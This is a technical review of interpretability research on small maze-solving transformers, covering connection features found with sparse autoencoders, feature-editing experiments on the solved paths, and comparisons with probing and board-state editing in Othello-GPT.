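For each connection, the team replaced one head's output at the closing semicolon with that head's average output in mazes without the connection. It did this for 500 examples, one head at a time, and measured how much the connection's feature changed. In the 3×3 example, replacing head 3's output at the semicolon of (2,1) ↔ (1,1) should remove most of the information about the even cell, (1,1), so the feature should weaken if it depends on both cells.

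In Stan, the features did respond to the heads identified by the attention analysis. For both rightward and downward connections, the heads' effects on the features divided the maze grid between the heads in the same way as the lengths of the vectors they write. This is causal evidence about how the features arise, but not about how they affect the path.

The published values show where in the maze each head has the most influence, but not which heads have more influence than others. The team scaled each head's effects to make the largest one 100%, so even a head with only weak effects would reach 100% somewhere.

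Terry's heads also clearly affected its features, but the team could not find a pattern in which head affected which connection. The heads and features therefore agree in detail in Stan, but in Terry the results show only that the first-layer heads contribute to the connection features.

### Walls and the remaining features

The trees identified features only for connections, not for walls. In the 3×3 example, Terry would have eight connection features, each active at its own semicolon, and no features at any semicolon for the four walls. This is expected, because detecting a wall requires the whole adjacency list, which isn't complete until the last semicolon. If Stan or Terry represents walls explicitly, it must do so at later tokens, and probably in later layers. Jirpy's walls were easiest to read at PATH_START after layer 2, but the published features of Stan and Terry come only from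 the first block.

Such features are arguably not a map, because each one only repeats, in another form, a connection that the three tokens before a semicolon already name. The new form is more useful to the later layers, since one vector now holds what was spread over several tokens, but it alone does not show which connections meet.

In Stan, the way the heads build these vectors may supply that information. The connections (0,0)-(0,1) and (0,1)-(0,2) share the odd cell (0,1), so head 7 would write much the same vector for (0,1) at both semicolons. The two records would then share a component for (0,1), which a later head could use to get from one connection to the next. Nobody has tested whether Stan does this.

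Most of the SAEs' features do not correspond to single connections. Even if each of the 84 possible connections had its own feature, those features would make up only about 4% of the 2,048 in Terry's SAE. Spies and colleagues found the same kinds of features in both models, and the most common kind responds in a distributed way that is hard to interpret. On average, 21 features are active at a token in Terry and 28 in Stan. At a semicolon, the decision trees explain one or two of the active features.

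Many of the other active features may be weak. In Terry, active features have an average strength of about 0.5, while the feature for (4,4)-(4,5) reaches 4.7. The team suggests that a higher sparsity penalty might suppress the features that are hard to interpret. That would make the set of features cleaner, but the model's own vectors would not change and would still contain whatever information the suppressed features had captured.

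## Interventions: editing a connection and observing the path

The decision trees identified features in Terry and Stan that each mark a single connection in the maze, but a feature can mark a connection without affecting the path the model produces. To find out whether the models use these features, Spies and colleagues switched them on and off during a run and checked whether the paths changed to match.

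### The procedure

An edit takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt up to the end of the first layer, and use the SAE to convert the residual stream vectors into feature strengths.
2. Change the strength of one connection's feature at every semicolon. To add the connection, set the feature to the highest value it reached in a small set of mazes. To remove the connection, set it to zero.
3. Convert the changed strengths back into vectors with the SAE, and put these in place of the model's own.
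4. Run the remaining five layers and let the model write its path.
5. Compare this path with the solution of the edited maze.

At semicolon *i*, the new vector is

$$x'_i = \hat{x}_i + (v - f_{k,i})\, d_k$$

where *x̂_i* is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction, *d_k* is the direction of the connection's feature, *f_{k,i}* is the feature's strength before the edit, and *v* is its new strength. The prompt stays the same throughout. Its adjacency list still describes the original maze, so if the path follows the edited maze, the changed vectors must be responsible.

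An added connection has no entry in the list and therefore no semicolon of its own, so the team switched its feature on at every semicolon. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero everywhere, which in effect changes only one vector because the feature is almost always exactly zero already at the semicolons of other connections.

The team ran 200 examples for each connection and scored only those the model had predicted correctly before the edit, so that errors it already made were not attributed to the edit. If the examples were about as hard as the mazes in the models' accuracy tests, roughly 193 of the 200 would qualify for Stan and 189 for Terry.

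### Four additions to one maze

The 3×3 example has four walls between neighbouring cells, so there are four connections to add. The original path from (0,0) to (2,0) takes six steps.

| Added connection | Shortest path in the edited maze | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0)-(1,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | 2 |
| (0,1)-(1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0) | 4 |
| (1,1)-(1,2) | the original path, or an equally long one through (1,1) | 6 |
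| (1,0)-(1,1) | the original path | 6 |

A researcher would add the connection (0,0)-(1,0) by switching on its feature at all eight semicolons. The first semicolon would then encode two connections, its original (2,1)-(1,1) and the new one, although no semicolon in training marked the end of more than one.

The last two rows show a difficulty with scoring. A model that ignored these edits would still write a correct path, so only additions that should change the path can show that an edit works. Spies and colleagues count an edit as accurate if the model's behavior is consistent with it. If their examples included additions that should not change the path, some of the successes would not be evidence about the feature.

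Adding a single connection that shortens a path in a tree maze also creates a loop, because the two cells it joins already had a path between them. Stan and Terry were trained only on tree mazes, so following the edited maze correctly requires choosing the shorter of two routes, a choice that never arose in training.

A useful removal test has to start from a maze with a loop. In a tree maze, removing a connection on the path cuts off the target, and removing any other connection leaves the path unchanged. In the 3×3 example, the prompt would have nine entries, including (0,0)-(1,0), and the model should take the two-step route. It should switch to the six-step route when the feature for (0,0)-(1,0) is turned off. The team seems to have built its removal tests this way, since it describes the prompts as containing an additional connection to be removed.

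### Terry's feature 250

In the published example, Spies and colleagues added the connection (1,2)-(1,3) to a maze by switching on Terry's feature 250. They show the correct path before and after the addition, along with two paths Terry generated. For the first, they replaced Terry's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions without changing the feature strengths, and Terry still solved the original maze. For the second, they also switched on feature 250, and Terry generated a path as if the maze contained the added connection.

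The first run is an important control because it shows that the reconstruction alone did not change the path. Without it, a route through a wall would be weak evidence, because Jirpy often crossed walls with no intervention, and disturbing a model's vectors might cause the same kind of mistake. The two runs had the same prompt and differed only in the strength of one feature at the semicolons.

### Success rates and the strength of the edit

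Across all connections, additions worked better than removals. Spies and colleagues present Terry's success rates only in plots, so the size of the difference is uncertain. For Stan, they report that additions worked in 35% of cases and that every removal failed.

If every scored addition should have changed the path, a model that ignored the edits would have scored zero. In that case, 35% would be a substantial effect, although Stan would still have failed to follow the edited maze most of the time. The figure alone does not show whether the failures were paths through the original maze, which would suggest that the edit was too weak, or invalid paths, which would suggest that it had disrupted the model.

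The team also tried adding connections with a fixed strength of 10 for every feature. This was mostly less effective, which the team takes as a sign that the models are sensitive to feature strength. In the examples that most activate the features for (4,4)-(4,5), Terry's feature reaches 4.7 and Stan's reaches 12.0, so a strength of 10 is more than twice the observed maximum for Terry's feature but somewhat below it for Stan's. If other connections are similar, the fixed edits may have been too strong for Terry and too weak for Stan.

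It is also not entirely clear how strong the main edits were. In the main text, Spies and colleagues describe setting each feature to its highest observed value. In an appendix, they describe calculating new strengths "based on the modified input", which would mean running the model on a prompt that includes the extra connection and using the resulting strength. The two methods could give different values, since a feature's usual strength may be well below its maximum. Raising the strength gradually from zero would be more informative than either method, because it would show at what strength the path changes and whether that is within the feature's normal range.

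### Are additions really easier than removals?

Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers may rely more on the presence of a connection cue than on its absence. Stan's failed removals cannot support this, because the prompts contained the extra connection, which made them longer than Stan could handle. It would have failed whether or not the team edited the feature.

The scoring rule makes Stan's removals even harder to interpret. If "original prediction" means Stan's answer to the long prompt, hardly any examples should have qualified for scoring. If it means the answer to the maze without the extra connection, the examples would qualify, but Stan would fail because of the prompt. Either way, the results don't show how well Stan responds when a feature is switched off.

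The evidence for an asymmetry therefore comes from Terry, and in the tests on Terry the two kinds of edit also differed in several other ways, most obviously in the number of positions they changed. In a full 5×5 tree maze, an addition changes the vectors at 24 semicolons, while a removal changes the vector at only one.

How much this matters depends on how later heads read the semicolons. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over *n* of them. A real connection, with strength *f* at one semicolon, and an added connection, with strength *m* at all of them, then contribute

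$$\text{real: } \frac{f}{n}\, W_{OV}\, d_k \qquad\qquad \text{added: } m\, W_{OV}\, d_k$$

to the head's output. Since *m* is the highest value observed, the added connection's contribution would normally be at least *n* times as large. Removing a real connection would take away only the small contribution on the left. If the head instead put all its attention on one semicolon, this advantage would disappear. Nobody has established which of these is closer to how Terry's later heads work.

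The prompt also makes connections harder to remove than to add. Switching off the feature for (0,0)-(1,0) leaves the tokens for both cells next to each other in the list, where later layers can attend to them directly. Other features at the same semicolon may also carry some of the information. The list doesn't include walls, so no token conflicts with an added connection.

A simpler form of the team's interpretation is that presence may matter more than absence because of how the prompt describes a maze, not because of anything general about transformers. A model trained on lists of walls could help distinguish these explanations. If adding features is easier in general, adding a wall to such a model should be easier than removing one, so closing a passage should be easier than opening one.

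An addition also starts from a tree maze of the kind Terry trained on, whereas a removal starts from a maze with a loop. Additions lead to shorter paths than removals, and a longer path gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In the 3×3 example, the model has to write two correct steps after the addition and six after the removal.

A fairer comparison would swap one connection for another at a single semicolon. In the 3×3 example, the entry (2,1) ↔ (1,1) only leads to a dead end. A researcher could switch off its feature at its semicolon and switch on the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) there at the same strength, which should shorten the path from six steps to two. The reverse swap would start from a prompt that lists (0,0) ↔ (1,0) in place of (2,1) ↔ (1,1), and should lengthen the path from two steps to six. Both edits would change one vector by a similar amount, and every semicolon would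 still carry exactly one connection. If opening the shortcut remained much easier than closing it, the number of edited positions could not explain the difference.

### An extra connection that Stan cannot read

Stan fails on prompts with more connections than its training prompts had. Surprisingly, it could sometimes use an additional connection when Spies and colleagues inserted it through the SAE. In their abstract, they describe this as an ability to reason about mazes with more simultaneously active features than occurred in training.

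The two methods differ in how they affect token positions. Adding an entry to the list moves the origin, the target and the path four positions later, where Stan's learned positional embeddings may no longer suit them, whereas adding a feature moves no tokens. The team concludes that Stan's maze-solving can generalise at least partly when it does not depend on the positional embeddings.

If the removal prompts were full 5×5 tree mazes with one extra connection, they listed 25 connections, and the last semicolon was at position 100. Stan's connectivity heads shift to the wrong cells only after that position, so the first layer may have recorded all 25 connections correctly. Stan's failure on these long prompts would then have to come mainly from the displaced tokens after the list. Running the SAE on the prompts could test this by showing whether the right feature is active at each semicolon.

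Each edit adds one connection, and Stan follows it in about a third of cases, so the later layers can sometimes generalise to more connections than the training mazes contained. This does not show that Stan could solve a full 7×7 maze if someone supplied all 48 connections as features. Adding two, five or ten connections at once would show how far the ability extends.

The finding that editing features works where adding tokens to the prompt fails is limited to Stan, since a model with rotary embeddings, such as Terry, may handle longer prompts.

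### Which representation is causal

The additions show that the path Terry outputs, and sometimes the path Stan outputs, depends on the vectors at the semicolons after the first layer. They also show that later layers respond to a connection's SAE feature much as they would to the connection itself. Changing the prompt would give less specific evidence, because adding the entry (0,0) ↔ (1,0) to the list should shorten a good maze solver's path however the model stores the connection.

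Ivanitskiy and colleagues published no interventions on the map they read from jirpy's vector at PATH_START. Spies and colleagues worked with other models and edited features for one connection at a time, at other tokens and at an earlier stage. Their results make it more plausible that a maze transformer would use a whole-maze map if it had one, but they do not show whether jirpy does.

In Terry or Stan, an edit at the semicolons might still take effect through PATH_START, if later layers collect the connections there and the model then chooses its steps from that map. Alternatively, each path token could get the connections it needs directly from the semicolons. To tell these apart, a researcher could add a connection at the semicolons while holding the PATH_START vectors at their unedited values in all later layers. If the path still changed, the model would not need a map at PATH_START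 to use the new connection. If the path stayed the same, the effect would have to pass through that token.

Neither core paper edits the model's representation of the target. The next steps listed on Ivanitskiy and colleagues' poster about the earlier models include giving a model a different goal and making it better at obeying constraints. Changing a model's goal was the project's original safety motive. The interventions on Stan and Terry change the maze the model is solving, so they don't show how the model represents its goal.

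### Controls with other features

Spies and colleagues do not report a control in which they switch on a randomly chosen feature. A random edit is unlikely to produce the exact solution of a particular edited maze, so the paths that match those solutions are already some evidence that the features matter. The control would be most useful for shortcuts that lead straight towards the target, because a model that no longer tracks the walls might take one just because it leads that way. Jirpy seems to have done this in some of its invalid paths.

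Features for other connections would make an even better control, because they have similar strengths and normally occur at semicolons. In the 3×3 example, adding (1,0)-(1,1) should leave the original path unchanged. If adding it made the model move from (0,0) straight down to (1,0), then the change of path after adding (0,0)-(1,0) might also result from general disruption.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a more complete set of controls on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer questions about factual statements deceptively, with "True" or "False", and studied a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The first was by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's:

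$$c_i = w^{\top} d_i$$

The second ranking ordered the features by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing an equally large set that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed about 1%. Most of the features that best matched the probe were therefore not the ones with the greatest effect on the answer.

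Spies and colleagues used decision trees to select the maze feature that best identifies each connection. Adding these features showed that they can affect the path, so they were a good choice. But the feature that best identifies a connection may not be the only one the model uses, or the one it uses most. If Terry also relies on features that the trees left out, removing the selected feature would leave part of the connection in place. Ranking the features at a semicolon by their effect on the next step, as Tiwari and colleagues did for answers, could reveal the omitted features.

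Removing more features does not always have a stronger effect. In Gemma, the share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with 126 removed. The lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect. A removal test in Terry should therefore increase the number of removed features gradually instead of removing everything that might be relevant at once.

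Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the original vector each edit removed. The 16 features closest to the probe accounted for 13.9% of the vector's length and the shared features for only 5.7%, yet removing the shared features changed more answers. The size of the edit therefore could not explain the difference. The same measurement for Terry's additions and removals would help show whether the apparent asymmetry comes from the number and strength of the edits.

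Two of the study's other checks would also be easy to adapt. The researchers confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each edit, which for mazes would mean checking that the path is valid in the edited maze and ends at the target. They also ranked the features on one half of the statements and measured the effects on the other half, where the order of the three sets stayed the same. The design carries over to mazes, but the percentages do not, because they come from one layer of one language model.

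### How far an edit should reach

An added feature could change a path either by making (1,0) a more likely next token whenever the current cell is (0,0), or by changing the map the model uses to choose its whole route. Both would produce the same two-step path from (0,0) to (2,0).

A different origin and target can distinguish them. From (2,1) to (0,0), the original route goes through (2,2) and takes five steps. With (0,0)-(1,0) added, the shortest route takes three: (2,1), (2,0), (1,0), (0,0). Its first step goes left, into what used to be a dead end, and it doesn't cross the new connection until the third step. A nudge that acted only next to the new connection would not affect that first step. An overall success rate can include both kinds of case, so scoring them separately would be useful.

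A stricter test would keep the edited maze fixed and try every pair of cells as endpoints. The 3×3 maze has 36 pairs, ignoring direction. Adding (0,0)-(1,0) should have these effects:

| Effect on the shortest path | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|
| A shorter path through the new connection | 7 |
| A second path of the same length | 5 |
| No change | 24 |

One edit therefore gives 36 predictions to test. The origin and target come after the adjacency list and cannot influence the vectors at the semicolons, so a researcher could edit those vectors once and reuse them with every origin-target pair. If the model switched to the new connection in the seven cases where it helps, and did not use it in the 24 where it does not help, the model would be using the connection as part of a map.

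Researchers can also measure how an edit spreads inside a model. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) did this in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* for two networks that refine their answers over repeated cycles. One is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the type of network in which Rodrigues and Kang found readable but apparently unused directions. The other is the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a single module for both high-level and low-level updates.

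For each maze, the researchers added random noise to the vector of one cell *v* and measured how much the vector *z_u* of every cell *u* changed. They then calculated the share of the total change that stayed near the source:

$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} \lVert \Delta z_u \rVert}{\sum_u \lVert \Delta z_u \rVert}$$

Here *N*(*v*) contains the cells at most one step away along the maze path. The baseline share, if the effect had no tendency to stay nearby, would be about 0.026. Within a high-level update, the share was 0.373 in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and 0.580 in the Tiny Recursive Model, which means much of the effect stayed close to the edited cell. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed the effect from one cycle to the next in the Tiny Recursive Model, the share fell to 0.039, only slightly above the baseline, and the local changes had spread over most of the path.

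A low share can also mean that the edit had only a faint effect everywhere. The researchers therefore chose a noise level meant to weaken the model's prediction at the edited position by about 30%, and checked that each edit had a clear effect at its source before interpreting how far it spread.

They found another reason for caution in MTU3D, a model that identifies objects in three-dimensional indoor scenes. Attention in its main encoder was stronger between nearby objects, but when they restored a single object's vector, the benefit was no more concentrated on that object's neighbours than expected by chance. An orderly attention pattern, like those of the connectivity heads, is therefore not enough to show where information has its effect.

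The method would need changes for Terry because the two recursive networks have a vector for each cell of the grid, while Terry has vectors for the tokens of a list in random order, and information can only move forwards through that list. A researcher could add a connection at one semicolon and track the changes layer by layer at later semicolons, grouped by how far their connections are from the new one in the maze. If the changes spread first to connections that share a cell with the new one and then to those further along, Terry would be linking its separate records into routes. If the changes appeared only at the path tokens, Terry would more likely be looking up each connection as needed.

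## Comparison with transformers trained on Othello

The wall probes that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used on jirpy came from research on the board game Othello, which had already found strong evidence of an internal map in small transformers. A list of Othello moves records where each disc was placed but not its current colour, so a network has to work out the board, whereas a maze prompt names every connection. This difference affects how much the maze results show.

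### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, 512-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. As in the maze task, the tokens don't show which squares are adjacent. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the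 time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. Another copy of the model, trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had an error of 1.7% on Othello-GPT's seventh layer. Their error on the untrained network was about 25%, so their low error came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned.

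To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the team changed its vectors until the probe reported a different colour for one square. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so they moved the vector *x* in small steps:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the board that the probe reads, *B'* is the board the researchers want it to read, *L* measures the difference between them, and α is the step size. The researchers edited the vector at the latest move in a chosen layer and every layer after it. If they had edited only one layer, later layers could have restored information about the original board from earlier moves.

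If the edited board has *N* legal moves, a successful edit should make those the network's *N* most probable moves. The error score counts the illegal moves among the network's top *N* and the legal moves missing from them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an average of 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with this method. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been recalling similar games.

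### Mine and theirs

Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never exceeded 75.0% with the original labels.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

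$$c = m \cdot t$$

A linear probe can compute weighted sums of *m* and *t*, but not their product. A direction that identifies black discs on black's turns will therefore identify white discs on white's turns. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded where the linear probe failed.

The maze models that solved mazes well but had no linearly readable map may likewise store the maze in terms that no linear probe can convert into walls.

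With a direction for each state of each square, editing the board took only one addition per layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

where *p_d* is the probe's direction for the desired state. Over 1,000 test cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors when it changed a disc's owner, about as good as the earlier method. When it erased a disc, it left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

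Spies and colleagues suspect that learned positional embeddings explain why edits along probe directions failed in maze models. However, probe edits work on the Othello models in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which all use learned embeddings, so learned embeddings alone do not cause the failure. If the explanation is right, something about the maze task or the way its prompts list connections must also contribute.

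### How Othello-GPT works out the board

The network needs almost no computation to tell whether a square is occupied. A square never becomes empty again after a player puts a disc on it, so the network only has to check whether the list of moves includes that square. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones using the network's activations, with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention heads and 98.9% just after them. The heads copy the earlier moves to the current position, much as Stan's and Terry's connectivity heads copy two cells to a semicolon.

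Determining who owns a disc is harder, because ownership depends on all the captures since the disc was placed. The probes' overall accuracy rose gradually through the network, from 90.9% to 99.6%. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a board coded as "mine" and "theirs". The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted the direction for a flipped disc, the average number of errors, measured against the board on which that disc had not been flipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

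Othello-GPT seems to use both its internal representation of the board and shortcuts to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough by then, because a larger share of the empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network still seems to use it. A maze model could likewise combine a map with a rule of thumb such as heading towards the target.

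### What the moves alone give away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether even 75% accuracy on black and white shows that a network has learned something about the board. The paper calculates a "floor", the accuracy possible from simple facts about the input without the network. For Othello, these facts include whether anyone has played on a square, who did, and how long ago. Together they describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

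If *A* is a probe's accuracy and *F* is the floor, the share of the remaining room that the probe covers is

$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

The highest possible accuracy is 1, since the moves completely determine the board. A share of 0 means the probe is no more accurate than predictions from the simple facts, and a negative share means it is less accurate. Garg calculated the floor twice, first with the best of several decoders, including nonlinear ones, and then with a linear decoder.

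| Labels | Linear probe | Best floor | Share above it | Linear floor | Share above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.762 | −0.07 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.803 | 0.93 |

With black and white labels, giving a probe the network's vector as well as the simple facts lowered its accuracy by 0.001, so the linear probe provides no evidence that the network tracks captures. With mine and theirs labels, the same addition raised accuracy by 0.18, so that representation contains a great deal of information beyond the placement of discs.

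A nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate, which is 45% of the way from the best baseline to perfect accuracy. This probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about nine tenths of the way from the same baseline to perfect accuracy.

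The result also depends on which facts count as simple. If the decoder gets only the move number and the square's location, the baseline falls to 0.62, and even the linear black-and-white probe closes a third of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A decoder that roughly estimated captures would raise the baseline and lower the share of the gap that each probe closes.

### Sparse autoencoders on Othello

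SAEs worked less well on Othello at first, as Robert Huben and colleagues reported in *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT* (2024). The 180 features match three possible states for each of the 60 squares where players can move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, nevertheless cite the report among studies in which SAEs recovered board states, along with a later paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) that used board games to measure progress in training SAEs. Cao and colleagues also decoded the board with their own SAEs.

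*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* examined SAE features in each layer of an Othello model, using ten random starting points. Features in the first layer mostly marked corners and edges, while those in the second and fourth layers concentrated on the central squares, where discs often change colour. The researchers preferred these patterns to the less structured ones they got from linear probes.

However, their standard for a match was fairly loose, since they kept any feature with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found features for "stable" discs, which can no longer change colour, but these varied between starting points. The researchers acknowledge that such features may combine simpler ones for edges and corners. The connection features in Terry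 and Stan were much more clear-cut.

The difference may be due more to where the researchers looked than to how clearly the two kinds of model organise information. In the maze input, each semicolon closes exactly one connection, so an ideal SAE needs only one of 84 possible connection features to be active there. An Othello vector has to represent the whole board. If an SAE had a feature for each state of each square, 64 of them would be active at every move. Fewer would be active if empty squares had no features, but the number would still grow as the board filled up. The SAEs for Terry and Stan averaged only 21 and 28 active features per token.

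Such a large set of active features incurs a high sparsity penalty. An SAE can lower the penalty by using one feature for several squares that often have the same state, even if the network stores each square separately. Linear probes have no such penalty, which may explain why they could read almost the whole board while early SAEs found so few of its parts.

An SAE trained on jirpy at PATH_START would help test this explanation. The vector there would have to encode every connection in the maze, and a full 6×6 tree maze has 35. If crowding caused the trouble in Othello, that SAE should also have difficulty finding one feature per connection.

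### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

The models failed in between 2.8% and 6.2% of attempts to produce two moves in a row. If the errors on the two moves were independent and equally rare, fewer than 0.2% of attempts should have failed. A legal second move requires only an updated board, not strategy, although Yuan and Søgaard relate the difficulty to planning ahead. Similarly, Jirpy predicted single tokens along a correct path much more reliably than it produced complete rollouts.

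Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal vectors by learning a linear transformation from one model's vectors to another's, in some tests without specifying which vectors belonged to the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy and regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The result shows that different models arrive at similar arrangements of vectors, but the models all received the same moves, and simple facts about those moves already give the right state for about 80% of squares. Similarity between models also does not show that any of them uses the board to choose a move, which the edits to Othello-GPT tested.

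Chawla and colleagues trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

Editing the board in one game with a probe trained on another worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. This held for ordinary Othello and the game with disappearing discs, even though their probe directions were only moderately similar. With scrambled tokens, the directions for the two games initially had a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Rotating the whole space raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned in the same way. The models had therefore learned much the same board for both games, despite the different tokens.

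Many move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that turns only the outermost discs. For such sequences, Chawla and colleagues measured how the model divided its probability between next moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Without an edit, 48% of this probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering a small group of components raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. As a control, the team steered a similar attention head outside the group, and the share did not change.

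These results come from one model size and equal mixtures of two games, but they suggest a test for mazes. Researchers could train a model on two sets of names for the same cells and check whether editing a connection feature found with one set changes the paths the model writes with the other. If it does, the feature represents a place in the grid and not just a pair of tokens.

### Detecting broken rules

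Cao and colleagues studied whether illegal moves can be detected from a network's vectors. They considered three violations: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three violations apart.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's vector moves from one turn to the next:

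$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

where *z_t* is the vector after the fifth layer at move *t*. The detector compares each distance with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game, then looks for a point after which the steps become unusually short. Its AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves in general and 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing. Running it on the features of the best of eight types of SAE raised the overall figure to about 0.75.

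This is well above chance, but legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably. Cao and colleagues left causal tests to future work, so short steps may only correlate with violations. The method would suit jirpy, which often crossed walls on its way to the target. If jirpy's vectors changed distinctively at an illegal step, the model would contain information about the wall even as its path crossed it. That would support the idea that jirpy's map of the maze was right but something else overrode it.

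A network can also predict legal moves while modeling the game poorly. Cao and colleagues cite Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that an Othello network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The choice of training games thus affects how well a network handles unusual positions.

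### The two tasks side by side

| | Maze models | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the input states | Every connection, in random order | Every move, in order, but no changes of colour |
| What the model must compute | The walls, how the connections join up, and the route | Which discs each move turns, and who owns each disc now |
| Where the representation sits | Terry and Stan: one connection at each semicolon, after the first layer. Jirpy: the whole maze at PATH_START, clearest at layer 2 | The whole board at each move, clearest in the later layers |
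| Which edits work | Terry, and sometimes Stan: switching on a connection's SAE feature at every semicolon. Switching features off works less well in Terry | Changing a disc's owner or erasing a disc by adding a probe direction in every layer |
| Does the task need a goal and a route? | Yes | No, any legal move is a correct answer |

### Do the maze features only restate the prompt?

The table points to the main objection to calling the maze features a world model. Each feature only repeats a connection just listed in the prompt. The two cells before a semicolon always identify the connection, so Garg's floor *F* is 1 and a probe cannot score higher. Even a perfect score at a semicolon therefore cannot show that the model has worked out anything about the maze.

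The closest equivalent in Othello-GPT is its representation of empty squares, which also appears after the first attention heads and also restates the input. The case for an internal board depends instead on the discs that have changed owner, which the network can get right only by working through the captures.

A rearranged copy of the prompt could satisfy the definition that Spies and colleagues use, because it could preserve the maze's structure and affect the path. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria that address this problem.

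They start with a world *w*, such as a maze, and an observation α(*w*), such as its prompt. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the prompt into internal vectors. These contain a world model if a simple readout *g* can recover a simplified description φ(*w*) of the world:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

For a maze, φ(*w*) could specify which neighbouring cells are connected. The researcher has to decide in advance which readouts count as simple, for example only linear ones. Otherwise the readout could compute the connections itself, and the researcher could mistake this for a model in the network.

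Three further conditions separate interesting cases from trivial ones:

- The world model is **learned** if no equally simple function can read the same description directly from the input.
- It is **emergent** if no simple function can read it from the output, because otherwise the task itself would force the network to represent it.
- It is **causal** if it determines at least some varying aspect of the output, which researchers can test with edits.

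These criteria concern a network's internal state, not its performance, so a program that played noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table would have no world model. The criteria also do not require a network to predict the effects of actions. In practice, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect approximate matches, and they treat Othello-GPT as combining a world model with less reliable rules of thumb.

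| Condition | Terry's features, one semicolon at a time | Jirpy's map at PATH_START | Othello-GPT's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple readout | Yes | Yes, with some errors | Yes |
| Learned | No | Probably, but without a measured floor | Yes |
| Emergent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Yes, for added connections | Untested | Yes, alongside other methods |

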